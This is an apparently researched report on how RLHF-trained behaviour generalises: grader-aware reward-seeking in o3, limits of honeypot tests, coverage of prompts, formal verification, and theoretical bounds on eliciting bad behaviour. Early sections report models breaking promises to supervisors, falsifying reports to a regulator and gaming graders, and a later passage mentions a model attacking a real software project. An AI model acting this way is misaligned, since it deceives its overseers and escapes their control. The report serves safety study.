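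Højmark and colleagues applied this to versions of o3 saved at different stages of a reinforcement learning run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. The grader gap tended to grow as training went on. When the documents instead set two other parties against each other, such as users against a fictional EU regulation, the gap changed comparatively little. Training had made the model more responsive to graders, rather than to authority in general.

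They then tested honesty with a task in which the model promises a supervisor not to use a restricted tool but cannot finish without it. The documents described either a grader that rewards finishing the task and an OpenAI leadership that wants honesty, or a grader that rewards honesty and a leadership that wants the task finished. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty |
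|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version broke its promise at close to the 87% rate even before it saw any documents, so the documents about an honest grader made the larger difference. In that condition the model kept its promises even though it believed that OpenAI's leadership wanted the task finished no matter what, so it was honest when it thought honesty would score well. Højmark and colleagues found a similar pattern in a second test, where the model suffers negative consequences unless it falsifies reports to a regulator.

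Nobody knows how strongly o3 seeks reward, so the method needs a separate check. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained a version of gpt-oss-120b to exploit flaws in scoring. That version's average grader gap was 86 points, compared with 33 for the original model. Højmark and colleagues also trained three models, one to flatter the user, one the grader and one OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, each showed the largest gap in favour of the party it had been trained to flatter.

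These are good reasons to think the gap measures something real, but the o3 versions were never released, and they had not received the safety training that might have changed the result. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) repeated the measurement on the open model Olmo 3, before and after reinforcement learning with automatically checked rewards, and did not find the effect. This was a training-course project, and Olmo 3's reinforcement learning may have been too light or too different from o3's to produce the effect. The result still shows that reinforcement learning does not always turn a model into a reward-seeker that this method can detect.

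### Why varied training could favour reward-seeking

Varied training data have helped models generalise in several of the experiments on instructions, puzzles and honeypots, but they may also encourage models to seek reward. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues from Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces trait selection decomposition, a mathematical framework for the pressures that make a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, and seeking reward is one of them.

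*Physics of RL*, an essay with an earlier and simpler model, shows how this could happen. *Physics of RL* sorts a model's attempts at a task into those that involve reasoning about reward and those that do not. Suppose the first kind make up a share p of all attempts and succeed at rate a, while the others succeed at rate b. In the simplest version of such a model, training changes p at a rate proportional to

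p · (1 − p) · (a − b)

If reasoning about reward succeeds more often, it becomes more common, but slowly at first because p is small. Meanwhile, the model also learns tricks specific to the task. In a single environment, these may raise b to the level of a before p has grown much, and selection for reasoning about reward then stops.

When a model is trained in many environments, the habit of asking what the grader wants can carry over from each to the others, so they all strengthen it, whereas a trick for one kind of coding task usually helps much less elsewhere. In the essay's simulations, the rarer a habit is at the start, the more environments it needs before it takes over, and the relation is close to a straight line on a log-log plot.

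The result depends on reasoning about reward giving an advantage on average, at least at first, and carrying over at least as well as task-specific skills do. The model also assumes that every attempt is either reward-seeking or not, and that getting better at a task in one way does not help with the other, which the essay calls probably unrealistic. The model is a way of generating hypotheses, and the o3 results do not test this one because they compare stages of a single run, not runs with different amounts of variety.

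Other strategies besides reward-seeking are also useful across many tasks. One reader of the essay pointed out that arithmetic probably generalises well too. The same goes for checking facts and working out what the user needs, so varied training could favour careful reasoning by the same mechanism. Reward-seeking and careful reasoning earn the same reward when the grader is accurate, so training favours neither, but reward-seeking earns more when the grader can be fooled. This argument implies that adding many new environments is much safer when their graders are accurate than when a model can cheat them.

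Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* treats reward-seeking as one of several motivations that training would favour about equally, and says it is far from certain that any of them will arise. Changing the training instructions so that misbehaviour no longer conflicts with them may let well-aligned motivations earn nearly as much reward.

### Observations that would separate care from reward-seeking

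OpenAI's beneficial-trait results fit both readings. One control, for example, rewarded helpfulness but did not directly reward honesty. A model would need rewards for honesty to learn to care about it, but a reward-seeker would also need them to learn that graders look for honesty.

Cheating less on impossible coding tasks seems to be better evidence of care, since a cheat could pass the tests that the model can see. However, a task with no honest solution also looks like a trap, so a model might avoid cheating only because it had learned from the health conversations that graders punish invented claims.

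Prompts from real users should contain fewer signs of a test. The trained model beat the baseline on 14 of 16 evaluations built from such data, by an average of 3.6 percentage points. The whole improvement is therefore unlikely to depend on artificial-looking prompts, although the advantage here is smaller than the 9.1 points across all 53 evaluations. The model could still be seeking reward, because a model may expect a grader or monitor even in ordinary use.

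Jagadeesh and colleagues fine-tuned two models to give bad medical advice. One had received the beneficial-trait training, and the other came from before any reinforcement learning. Both got worse at health questions, but on the general misalignment evaluation the first model's score fell by 0.08 and the second's by 0.36. The bad medical training therefore affected other behaviour much less in the model with the beneficial traits. A well-established good character would explain this, but Jagadeesh and colleagues accept that a lot of reinforcement learning of any kind might have the same effect, since the comparison did not include a model with standard reinforcement learning alone.

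Reading the models' reasoning is of limited help, because a model can act on a belief about its grader without writing it down, and its written reasoning often does not determine its actions. In tests designed to bring out reward-seeking, the two o3 versions mentioned graders in 30–32% of transcripts but took actions aimed at the grader in 39–42%.

The most direct experiment would apply the contrastive method to OpenAI's beneficial-trait model and its baseline. One set of documents would describe a grader that rewards confident answers while users want honest uncertainty, and the other set would describe the reverse. If the model has learned to value honesty, its answers should change little between the two sets, but if it has learned what graders reward, its answers should follow the grader. The experiment would need to include agentic tasks as well as chats, because Højmark and colleagues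 expect that a model may try to satisfy users in ordinary conversation and still reason about graders in settings that resemble its reinforcement learning.

The two readings also predict different results from the next correction. A model with a general concern for honesty should apply it widely, whereas a reward-seeker may learn only what graders reward in that kind of situation. Some preliminary evidence comes from the anti-scheming training that OpenAI and Apollo Research gave to o3 and o4-mini. Højmark and colleagues report that it generalised significantly worse when the model was more aware of its graders.

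## Why can no training set cover every prompt?

A training set can contain only a tiny fraction of the prompts a model could receive, so the model's behaviour on nearly every prompt depends on generalisation. Developers can try to cover every kind of prompt instead, but nobody has a complete list of kinds. New kinds also appear after training, and developers cannot safely recreate some of the most important ones in training. Formal verification can prove how a network behaves on infinitely many inputs, but so far it works only for networks far smaller than today's language models and for properties much simpler than good behaviour.

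### Counting prompts

Many language models have a vocabulary of about 100,000 tokens, so there are 100,000^100 = 10^500 possible prompts of 100 tokens, or roughly 75 English words. Nearly all of these are gibberish. But if only ten tokens made sense at each step, given the words so far, there would still be 10^100 sensible prompts. Many of these would be the same request in different words, but even if half of the 100 choices affected only the wording, there would be 10^50 different requests.

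InstructGPT's reinforcement learning used about 31,000 prompts. If a developer had trained a model on a billion new prompts every second since the Big Bang, the model would have seen about 4 × 10^26, or fewer than one in 10^23 of those requests. Longer prompts are even harder to cover, since every extra token multiplies the number of sensible prompts by ten. An agent's prompt can include whole files, web pages and the results of earlier actions, and may be many thousands of tokens long.

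The huge number of possible prompts does not rule out good behaviour on all of them. There are also about 10^100 ways to choose two 50-digit numbers, and a short program can add any such pair correctly, although nobody has tried more than a few, because it follows a rule that covers every pair. A language model that had learned a sufficiently general way of treating people well could behave well on 10^100 prompts for the same reason. Good behaviour on nearly all prompts has to come from something general in the model, because the model will never have seen those prompts before.

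### No complete list of kinds

Coverage therefore has to mean covering kinds of prompt, and a developer can divide prompts into kinds as finely as they like. OpenAI's conversations about beneficial traits combined 15 traits with 12 domains, for 180 combinations. Adding ten languages, ten formats and ten sets of tools would make 180,000. Training does not need an example of each if the model handles language, format and subject independently. A model that corrects false premises in English and writes good Swahili may well correct them in Swahili. But some models refuse a request in English and answer it in a rarer language, so independent handling is not guaranteed.

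A useful list would also have to reflect the differences between prompts that affect the model's behaviour. For example, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse in one honeypot when the AI had a random name instead of Claude. Few people would have listed the AI's name as something to vary in training. Developers mostly discover such differences through failures. Tests on sampled prompts can estimate how often a model fails, but they don't produce a complete list of these differences.

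In *The Alignment Trap*, Yao (2025) argues that safe machine learning is a logical contradiction. People use machine learning because they cannot write down all the rules for a task. Yao claims that teaching a model to be safe takes comprehensive examples of every safety rule, and that producing them would require the complete set of rules that nobody can write down.

The weak point in Yao's argument is the claim that the examples must be comprehensive. InstructGPT followed instructions in French after training on hardly any French. People can also often recognise a bad answer without being able to state the rule it breaks, and RLHF relies on this by having them compare answers. Yao's argument still supports the more modest claim that nobody can certify that a set of examples includes everything important.

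### Changes after training

Even a complete list of kinds of prompt would go out of date, because the right answer to a question can change. For example, 3-SAT is a standard computer science problem in which a program has to decide whether any choice of true and false values makes a logical formula true. Until October 2026, a model asked whether 3-SAT needs exponential time could reasonably answer that many results in the field assumed so. On 26 October, OpenAI announced an algorithm that refutes this assumption, known as the exponential-time hypothesis. *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post by the computer scientist Lance Fortnow on the blog Computational Complexity, explains the result. A model trained before the announcement will probably give the old answer unless it looks the question up.

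Other changes bring new inputs. A company may connect a model to a payment system that did not exist during its training. Users find out what the model does well and begin to trust it with harder tasks. Agents also read text from other AI systems, some of which may be newer than their training data. On a long task, the model's actions partly determine what it sees next, so a model that acts a little differently from its predecessor can reach situations the predecessor never did.

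Developers can retrain a model after the world changes, but until they do, people use the model in the new conditions. A general habit of checking current information prepares a model for many changes in advance.

Training cannot include some conditions that don't exist yet. *Giving AIs safe motivations* (Carlsmith, 2025) gives the examples of a world in which someone has actually cured cancer and one in which the AI itself has become much more intelligent. Other inputs are too scarce, since a developer might manage a few tasks that take many months or need very expensive infrastructure, but not enough for training.

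### Inputs that cannot be staged

Carlsmith uses the term "dangerous inputs" for contexts in which an AI could really succeed at going rogue, such as a real opportunity to copy itself to computers its developer does not control. A developer who relies on the model's good motives needs to know that it would turn the opportunity down. The direct test is to offer it the opportunity, but if the model takes it and humans lose control, the developer cannot try again. Training and testing therefore have to use safe inputs, and the good behaviour has to carry over to the dangerous ones. Carlsmith calls this "generalization without room for mistakes".

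A honeypot evaluation gives a model a fake opportunity to misbehave. Unlike in a real one, misconduct could not succeed, and a capable model may notice this. GPT-6 Astra, for example, usually noticed the fabricated tool results in the simulations that followed the UK AISI incident. A model that behaves well only when it suspects a test will pass every honeypot it recognises.

More realistic scenarios help, but realism eventually conflicts with safety. The most convincing way to test whether a model will attack outside targets is to give it access to the real internet. Claude Mythos 5 had this access when it attacked a real software project.

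The conflict gets worse as models improve. Carlsmith points out that a superintelligent system highly skilled at hacking might be dangerous to run under most existing cybersecurity, and that one highly skilled at manipulation might be dangerous to talk to at any length. Inputs that were safe for testing a weaker model would then be dangerous with a stronger one. Good behaviour on the first dangerous inputs a model meets is meaningful evidence that the training worked, but each later move to new dangerous inputs also has to succeed without a safe test beforehand.

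Confidence is still possible. Carlsmith is quite sure that his best friend Bob would not kill him given the chance, although Bob has never had one. Engineers landed people on the Moon at the first attempt. The AI also has to behave well only on the dangerous inputs it will actually meet, not on every conceivable one. Developers can run huge numbers of safe tests at computer speed, and Carlsmith finds it plausible that AI systems will soon go through much more behavioural testing than people do, even people in positions of great trust.

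The comparison with Bob is limited because trust in a friend also draws on long experience of how other people behave when they get such chances, and we have no similar record for AI systems. An AI might also be gaming its tests or reasoning in ways that nobody understands, and Carlsmith counts both among the main difficulties. He proposes first making sure that the model follows instructions on safe inputs and is not faking it, then studying how its behaviour generalises until researchers can justifiably expect it to follow instructions on the dangerous inputs too. He thinks this will take significant scientific progress.

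### What billions of parameters add

Many settings of a model's weights can fit the same training data but behave differently on other inputs. Machine learning researchers call this underspecification, and it occurs even in a model with two weights. Suppose the model multiplies its two inputs by w₁ and w₂ and adds the results. Its only training example has inputs (1, 1) and a target output of 2. All the weights below fit this example perfectly.

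| w₁ | w₂ | Output for (1, 1) | Output for (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 5 | −3 | 2 | 5 |

A linear model like this one with p weights and n independent examples has p − n directions in which the weights can change without affecting its answers on those examples. Language models are not linear, but they have a similar freedom, with billions of weights and often only tens of thousands of RLHF prompts.

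Baines and colleagues' experiment with trading crews shows the same thing in a large model. Two copies of the model learned from identical examples, but they usually made opposite choices when following the rules conflicted with saving money, because they had previously trained on different documents.

The starting point and the training method determine which of the many solutions a model reaches. In the two-weight example, ordinary gradient descent changes both weights by the same amount at each step. If the model starts from (0, 0), it ends at (1, 1) and outputs 1 for the new input (1, 0). If it starts from (3, 0), it ends at (2.5, −0.5) and outputs 2.5 for the same input. RLHF starts from a pretrained model, so the pretraining prior still influences any behaviour that the training prompts don't determine.

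Large networks often generalise better than small ones, although statisticians long expected a model with more parameters than examples to fit the noise in its data and generalise badly. Training favours some of the solutions that fit the data over others, and a larger network can represent good solutions that a smaller one cannot. For example, training on worked mathematics solutions improved Qwen3-14B on science questions but did little or nothing for weaker models. A small model can also receive the same 10^100 prompts as a large one. Parameter count alone therefore doesn't show whether good behaviour will carry over, and a smaller model isn't necessarily safer.

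Networks of any size also lack a rule that someone could read. A payment program might contain a line that blocks refunds over $1,000 without a manager's approval. That line covers every refund request, and a programmer can check it in a minute. In a network, any equivalent rule is spread across the weights. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) calls large networks "incomprehensible to humans".

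Researchers can now find some meaningful patterns inside language models, such as those associated with toxic personas, but these patterns do not fully explain what a model will do. Carlsmith thinks that understanding a model's internal processes would make its generalisation much easier to predict, but he warns that some of what models compute may have no explanation short enough to be useful. Larger models have more parameters to explain, though small networks are also hard to interpret.

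### Proving a property for every input in a region

Formal verification proves mathematically that a network has some property on every input in a region. It does not require anyone to read the network or go through the inputs one by one. Suppose one unit in a network outputs max(0, 2a − b), where a and b lie between 0 and 1. Then 2a − b lies between −1 and 2, so the output lies between 0 and 2 for all of the infinitely many possible inputs.

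The function max(0, x) is called a rectified linear unit, or ReLU, and many networks consist largely of such units. Bounds become less precise as they pass through several of them. Suppose a network calculates max(0, x) twice and subtracts one result from the other. The answer is always 0, but if x lies between −1 and 1, simple bounds allow anything from −1 to 1 because they ignore that both results come from the same x.

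A verifier can fix this by treating x ≥ 0 and x < 0 as separate cases. The ReLU is a straight line in each case, so the answer is exact. But each ReLU can double the number of cases, so a network with n of them may need 2^n cases.

Katz and colleagues developed Reluplex, a method that avoids most of this splitting. It extends a standard algorithm for solving linear constraints. It starts with values that may violate some constraints, corrects them step by step, and only occasionally splits a ReLU into two cases.

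Katz and colleagues used their verification method, Reluplex, on 45 networks from a prototype collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Each network had 300 ReLUs, so there could be 2^300 cases to check, or about 2 × 10^90. They proved several properties, for example that a network always outputs "no conflict" if the other aircraft is far enough away.

### How hard verification is

Katz and colleagues also showed that verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete. NP is the class of problems for which a proposed solution is quick to check. In verification, a solution is an input that violates the property, and running the network is enough to check it. NP-complete problems are the hardest in NP, and a fast algorithm for any one of them would give a fast algorithm for every problem in NP. An algorithm is fast in this sense if its running time grows no faster than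 some fixed power of the problem's size.

Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), also by Fortnow, gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with each other. Checking a list of 300 names is easy, but nobody knows how to find one much faster than by trying every group. The P versus NP question is whether fast algorithms exist for such problems, and it was still open in December 2026. Fortnow believes they do not.

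NP-completeness concerns the worst case. Even if no algorithm is fast on every instance, programs may work well on the instances people care about, as Fortnow notes and the aircraft networks illustrate. NP-completeness alone also doesn't mean that the worst case takes exponential time. Yao says that checking a powerful AI could take longer than the age of the universe because verification is coNP-complete, the counterpart of NP-complete for proving that no violation exists. That conclusion needs a further assumption about how long such problems take.

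The usual assumption was the exponential-time hypothesis. It states that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps on some formulas with n variables, where c is a constant greater than zero. OpenAI's algorithm needs about

2^O(n · log log n / √(log n))

steps. The exponent grows slightly more slowly than n, so for large enough n the total falls below 2^(cn) however small c is. Claims that verification must take exponential time lose their support if they relied on the hypothesis. The NP-completeness result never relied on it and still stands.

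A claim that has lost its support may still be true. Computational Complexity points out that the new algorithm brings no improvement for the travelling salesman problem, because translating that problem into 3-SAT adds too many variables. The algorithm could fail to improve network verification for the same reason.

The algorithm does not help in practice either. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculates that the algorithm amounts to exhaustive search on every formula with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, and no computer could store a formula that large.

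### The largest networks verified by 2026

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes what the best verification tools can do. For each problem, a tool must prove a property or find a counterexample within a time limit. The table shows some of the networks.

| Network | Parameters | Numbers in the input |
|---|---|---|
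| Sentence classifier | 4,000 | 30 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 5 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 |
| Image generators, each joined to a checking network | 500,000–68 million | 5 |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | 150,528 |

The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. The second-place tool, which two researchers built in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, settled 3,108. This suggests that verification software could now improve quickly.

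The high success rate partly reflects the choice of problems. There were only 18 for VGG-16, and they concerned changes to the pixels of particular images, in some cases a single pixel. The vision transformers use the same basic architecture as language models, but their designers had cut them to two or three layers to make verification feasible. These models classify only about 60% of small images correctly. The task was to prove that a model's classification of a given image stays the same when each pixel value changes by at most 1/255 of its range.

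One of the competition's organisers also ran α,β-CROWN on 60,000 problems of this kind, using image classifiers trained to make such proofs possible. The tool failed to finish 2,994 of them within 1,000 seconds each. One of the classifiers labelled about 85% of its test images correctly, but the tool could prove that it would stay right under small changes for only 60%.

Llama 3.1 405B has about 3,000 times as many parameters as VGG-16 and more than five million times as many as the vision transformers. Researchers have begun to work on this gap. Ladner and colleagues cite ZonoGPT, a 2026 paper in which Duong, Le and Nguyen work towards verifying large GPT models.

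The proofs also depend on the software that produces them. The tool in fourth place gave 94 answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. Many verification algorithms assume exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers, which can change the result for inputs very close to a boundary. The organisers hope to eventually require proofs that a separate program can check.

### Good conduct as a property to prove

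Even much faster tools would need a precise statement of what to prove. "No pixel value changes by more than 1/255" is such a statement, but nobody has a formula for "does not mislead the user". The region of inputs to check is just as hard to define. A verifier can check all the points near the numbers that represent one sentence, but many of those points correspond to no sentence, and a paraphrase may lie outside the region.

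A second network can sometimes stand in for the missing formula. In one of the competition's benchmarks, one network generates pictures of a vehicle at a requested distance and another estimates the distance from the picture. The verifier has to prove that the estimate is close to the requested distance. A developer could try to prove that a reward model gives a high score to every answer a language model produces in some region. But the proof would be about the reward model's judgement, including its errors.

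An agent's next input also depends on how the world responds to its last action, so a proof about the results of its actions needs a mathematical model of the world. The competition includes a controller for a simulated drone, where a small network models how the drone moves. Nobody has a comparable model of a company's email or of the internet.

Verification can still provide guarantees about the ordinary software around a language model. For example, a developer could prove that a payment program never issues a refund over $1,000 without a manager's approval, whatever the model outputs. That guarantee would hold for all 10^500 prompts, but it would cover only what passes through the payment program.

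## What do the mathematical results guarantee, and what do they rule out?

The mathematical guarantees for RLHF concern average behaviour on prompts from the same distribution as the training prompts. Most also assume coverage, meaning that the training data represent whatever people will later judge the model on. The impossibility results are narrower than their titles suggest. One shows that, under certain assumptions about the model, some prompt can bring out a bad behaviour that training has made rare but not eliminated. Others show that no procedure can check every possible AI system, though a developer may still be able to check a particular one.

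### The average over familiar prompts

A generalisation bound limits how far a model's performance on new data can differ from its performance on the training data. Li, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF*, a different group from the one behind *Model Spec Midtraining*, prove such a bound for RLHF. Training maximises the average of reward minus drift penalty over n training prompts, while the developer cares about the same average over the whole prompt distribution. Apart from logarithmic factors, the gap between the two averages shrinks in proportion to

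1 / √n

Reducing the gap to a tenth of its size therefore takes a hundred times as many prompts. InstructGPT's reinforcement learning used about 31,000 prompts, so by this formula the same reduction would have taken about 3.1 million.

The proof assumes that the true reward is linear, meaning that it is a weighted sum of numbers called features. A fixed function computes these features from the prompt and answer. One feature might record whether the answer corrects a false premise, and another how long it is. The features and weights must be limited in size, which also limits the reward. The trained model must multiply the starting model's probability for each answer by the exponential of a weighted sum of the same features, then rescale the results to add up to 1. The proof also assumes that training has access to the true reward, so the bound doesn't account for errors in a reward model.

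The most important assumption is feature coverage. A direction in the space of features is covered if the possible answers to some training prompt differ along it. Suppose one feature is whether the model deletes customer data, and no training prompt gives the model a chance to delete any. All the possible answers then have the same value for this feature, so training cannot determine its weight, and more prompts of the same kind will not help. Li and colleagues assume that, for every prompt and answer, the part of the features outside the covered directions shrinks at least as fast as 1/n.

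The theorem depends heavily on this assumption. A developer would most like to know whether new kinds of prompt involve something that training did not cover, and the theorem assumes the answer. Li and colleagues also analyse a stronger condition, under which the possible answers differ in every direction. With enough prompts, training then very probably recovers the true weights exactly. They think real prompts are usually too similar to meet this condition.

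Li and colleagues checked the 1/√n rate in simulations with 24 and 32 features, which confirm the formula in a setting where its assumptions hold. The version of the theorem closest to practice, in which each training step uses one randomly chosen prompt, adds an error that falls very slowly with the number of steps. The analysis needs about n⁴ steps for this error to shrink as fast as the rest. With 31,000 prompts that is about 10^18 steps, far more than anyone runs, so the theorem doesn't explain why RLHF works as well as it does after much shorter training. They also warn that people who rely on the bounds in safety-critical uses, where real preferences may not be linear, could underestimate alignment errors.

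### When the mix of prompts changes

Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, drop the assumption that the reward is linear and include the reward model's errors. They divide the total error into three parts, which come from the limited sample of prompts and answers, the reward model, and the capping of extreme values of the drift penalty. Developers often cap these values to keep training stable, but this slightly changes the objective.

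The sampling error again falls as 1/√n, where n is the number of prompts. Generating more answers to each prompt reduces only the part of this error that comes from the random choice of answers. The error from having too few prompts would remain even with a perfect estimate of how the model responds to each training prompt.

The second part of the error depends on how the prompts in use differ from those on which people compared answers. Tang and colleagues limit it to the reward model's typical error on its own training data, multiplied by a factor for the change in answers and by this factor for the change in prompts:

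C_prompt = √( average over labelled prompts of [ρ(x) / ρ_label(x)]² )

Here ρ(x) is how often prompt x occurs in use, and ρ_label(x) is how often it occurred in the comparisons. The factor is 1 if the two distributions are the same.

Suppose that half the prompts in use are agentic tasks and half are ordinary chats, and that within each kind the prompts resemble the labelled ones. If agentic tasks made up 1% of the labelled prompts, C_prompt is about 5. If they made up one in 10,000, it is about 50. Take a reward model with a typical error of 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. The bound allows an average error of up to 0.5 in the first case and 5 in the second. The second bound guarantees nothing, because an error on this scale cannot exceed 1. If the labelled prompts included no agentic tasks, C_prompt is infinite.

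These numbers are upper bounds, not predictions. A reward model may judge agentic tasks well even if it has never seen one, but the theorem cannot guarantee it. Anthropic trained Claude 4's helpful, honest and harmless behaviour almost entirely on chats, so a guarantee of this type would have been little help in predicting how the model would behave when it handled a company's email.

### Answers missing from the preference data

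Even on familiar prompts, the preference data may leave out answers that matter. *The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) compares RLHF with DPO and similar methods. It calls RLHF online because it uses answers the model generates during training, and DPO offline because it learns from a fixed set of answers.

The comparison depends on the ratio

π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)

where π(y|x) is the probability that a model gives answer y to prompt x, and π_ref is the starting model, which also wrote the answers that people compared. If the starting model gives an answer once in 1,000 attempts and the trained model gives it half the time, the ratio is 500. A high ratio means that the trained model often gives an answer that was rare or missing in the preference data, so its quality is uncertain.

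Global coverage means that a constant C limits this ratio for every possible model, every answer and every prompt in the distribution. Song and colleagues prove that this condition is necessary and sufficient for offline methods to have a performance guarantee. Online RLHF needs only partial coverage, in which the limit applies to models within a certain average distance of the starting model.

A case with three possible answers shows why. Suppose the starting model gives answers A and B half the time each and never gives C, and that people like A and B equally. The preference data then contain only A and B. A model that gives A 45% of the time, B 45% and C 10% fits these data just as well as the starting model, because it still gives A and B equal probability. DPO cannot detect C, which could be any answer, including a dangerous one. An online method generates C during training, and the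 drift penalty then counts heavily against it.

Real language models give every possible answer a probability above zero, so global coverage always holds for some C. But C must be at least as large as the number of possible answers, because the condition has to hold even for a model that always gives the starting model's least likely answer. For answers of 100 tokens, C is at least about 10^500, which is so large that the guarantee is useless.

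Partial coverage can also lead to large errors. A trained model could give an answer 10% of the time even though the starting model gave it only once in 220,000 attempts, and its average drift from the starting model, measured by the KL divergence, would still be below 1. The reward model would have been trained on almost no examples of that answer. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) similarly reports that the gap between training on the true reward and training on an imperfect one grows exponentially as the reward error gets larger and as the drift penalty gets weaker.

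Song and colleagues tested a hybrid that combines DPO with a drift penalty on newly generated answers. On Reddit summaries with a 2.8-billion-parameter model, GPT-4 judged the hybrid's summary better than the reference 50.5% of the time, compared with 44.4% for plain DPO. The hybrid also drifted less, and both results support their explanation. The theorem shows only that DPO can do badly when coverage fails, not that it always does worse. In Karouzos and colleagues' experiment with Llama, for example, DPO did about as well on news articles as two online methods.

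The coverage ratio compares answers only for prompts that occur in the distribution, so neither global nor partial coverage limits the answers to other prompts. A developer could have perfect coverage of answers to English questions and still have no guarantee for the same questions in Swahili.

### Bounds that give a useful number

Many generalisation bounds are vacuous for large models, meaning they allow any accuracy from 0% to 100%. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu, Alur and Kang, 2026) gives the first non-vacuous bounds for models with billions of parameters trained by reinforcement learning. A program assigns the rewards in this work, so the result does not cover training on human preferences.

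Their method measures how much information training added to the model. If someone can write down the whole change to the weights in a few hundred bits, the change cannot contain the answers to thousands of separate problems. A high training score then has to come from something more general. With m training prompts, many sampled answers to each, and a change of C bits, the accuracy on new prompts from the same distribution is, with 95% confidence, at least the training accuracy minus about

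√( (0.69·C + 2·ln C + 3.7) / 2m )

With 10,000 prompts, the formula subtracts about 6 percentage points for a change of 100 bits and about 19 for a change of 1,000 bits. An ordinary update might consist of ten million 16-bit numbers, for which the formula would subtract thousands of percentage points and so guarantee nothing.

Zhu and colleagues therefore had to make the change extremely small. They first trained a model in the usual way, then trained a copy to imitate it while adjusting very few numbers, and rounded those numbers. The copies kept 84–97% of the accuracy of the models they imitated. In mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries, the guaranteed accuracy was within 6–11% of what the copies achieved, and higher than the models' accuracy before training.

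This is progress because the guarantee applies to a trained model and gives a number that a developer could use, but it is still an average over one distribution of prompts. A model that is guaranteed to answer at least 70% of questions correctly may do anything on the other 30%. For a guarantee on a different distribution, Zhu and colleagues need a sample of its prompts and a way to score the answers, so the developer has to test the model on that distribution. They also leave out environments that change between training and use, such as live online tools.

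### How evidence in a prompt can change behaviour

In *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023) ask whether a model that usually behaves well must behave badly on some prompt. Using a framework called Behavior Expectation Bounds, they score every sentence from −1 (very bad) to 1 (very good) and study the average score of what the model writes after a prompt.

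They describe the model's probability for any text as a mixture of a badly behaved part and a well-behaved part:

P(text) = α · P_bad(text) + (1 − α) · P_good(text)

The weight α is how much the bad part counts before the model has read anything. A prompt is evidence about which part produced the text so far. By Bayes' rule, after the model has read a prompt s, the odds of the bad part are

[α / (1 − α)] · [P_bad(s) / P_good(s)]

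Suppose each sentence is typically e^β times more probable under the bad part than under the good part. (This β measures evidence and is unrelated to the drift penalty.) After n such sentences, the odds in favour of the bad part have grown by a factor of e^(nβ). The table shows the results for α = one in a million and β = 1.

| Sentences in the prompt | Weight of the bad part |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0001% |
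| 5 | 0.015% |
| 10 | 2.2% |
| 14 | 55% |
| 20 | 99.8% |

The odds are about even after 14 sentences, because ln(1,000,000) is about 13.8. Making the bad part a thousand times rarer adds only seven sentences. Training can therefore make a bad behaviour much rarer in ordinary use while only slightly lengthening the prompt needed to produce it.

Other safeguards in this model also lengthen the prompt needed to elicit bad behaviour, but they don't make it impossible. If a developer generates 16 answers and shows the user only the best one, the required length in the theorem grows by about three sentences at β = 1. A system prompt that encourages good behaviour increases the required length roughly in proportion to its own length. In a conversation, the language model's good replies count as evidence for the good part, so a user needs more text than in a single prompt.

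Wolf and colleagues estimated that ln(1/α) is between 18 and 30 and β between 5 and 20 for Meta's Llama 2 models, so one to six sentences would be enough to change the behaviour. In an experiment with the 13-billion-parameter chat version, the behaviour changed after about as many sentences as the theory predicted. But nobody can extract the "bad part" of a real model, so they substituted a copy fine-tuned to behave badly. The behaviours were also fairly mild, such as disagreeableness and opposition to immigration, and the models date from 2023.

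Wolf and colleagues also estimated that β was about five times larger for the chat model than for the pretrained model. They conjecture from this that RLHF may make bad behaviour rarer but also easier to tell apart from good behaviour, so each sentence of evidence has a larger effect.

### Do real models fit the mixture?

Any probability distribution can be split into two parts, so the mixture alone assumes very little. The strong assumption is that the bad part stays bad after every possible prompt. A model that has learned to respond well even after a long run of bad text would have no such part. The theorem therefore shows that making the bad part rarer is not enough as long as that part exists, but it doesn't rule out a model that behaves well on every prompt. RLHF on prompts that already contain a lot of bad text could in principle change how the model responds to that text, rather than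 just making the bad part rarer (lowering α).

The theorem also needs α to be above zero, which means the model must have a persistently bad part. An occasional bad sentence doesn't imply one. Language models give every token some probability, so any bad sentence has some chance of appearing. If a model produced a bad sentence once in a million sentences, at random and regardless of context, no prompt could make bad sentences more common.

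The two parts must also remain distinguishable as the prompt grows. In the worked example, the twentieth sentence shifts the odds as much as the first. If the evidence in the kth sentence were 1/k, reaching even odds would take about 560,000 sentences. If it were 1/k², the weight of the bad part would never exceed about five in a million, however long the prompt. Wolf and colleagues extend their theorem to some cases in which the evidence fades, but the required prompt length then grows differently.

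The last condition is that the prompt can hold enough sentences. Fourteen fit easily into any current model's input, so limiting prompt length protects a model only if each sentence provides very little evidence. If β were 0.001, the example would need about 14,000 sentences.

Millière (2023), in *The Alignment Problem in Context*, argues that the weakness is closely tied to what makes language models useful. They can learn a task from the prompt, for example from a few English sentences with their French translations, without any change to their weights. Millière concludes that a model this responsive to its prompt is intrinsically hard to align without severely reducing its capabilities.

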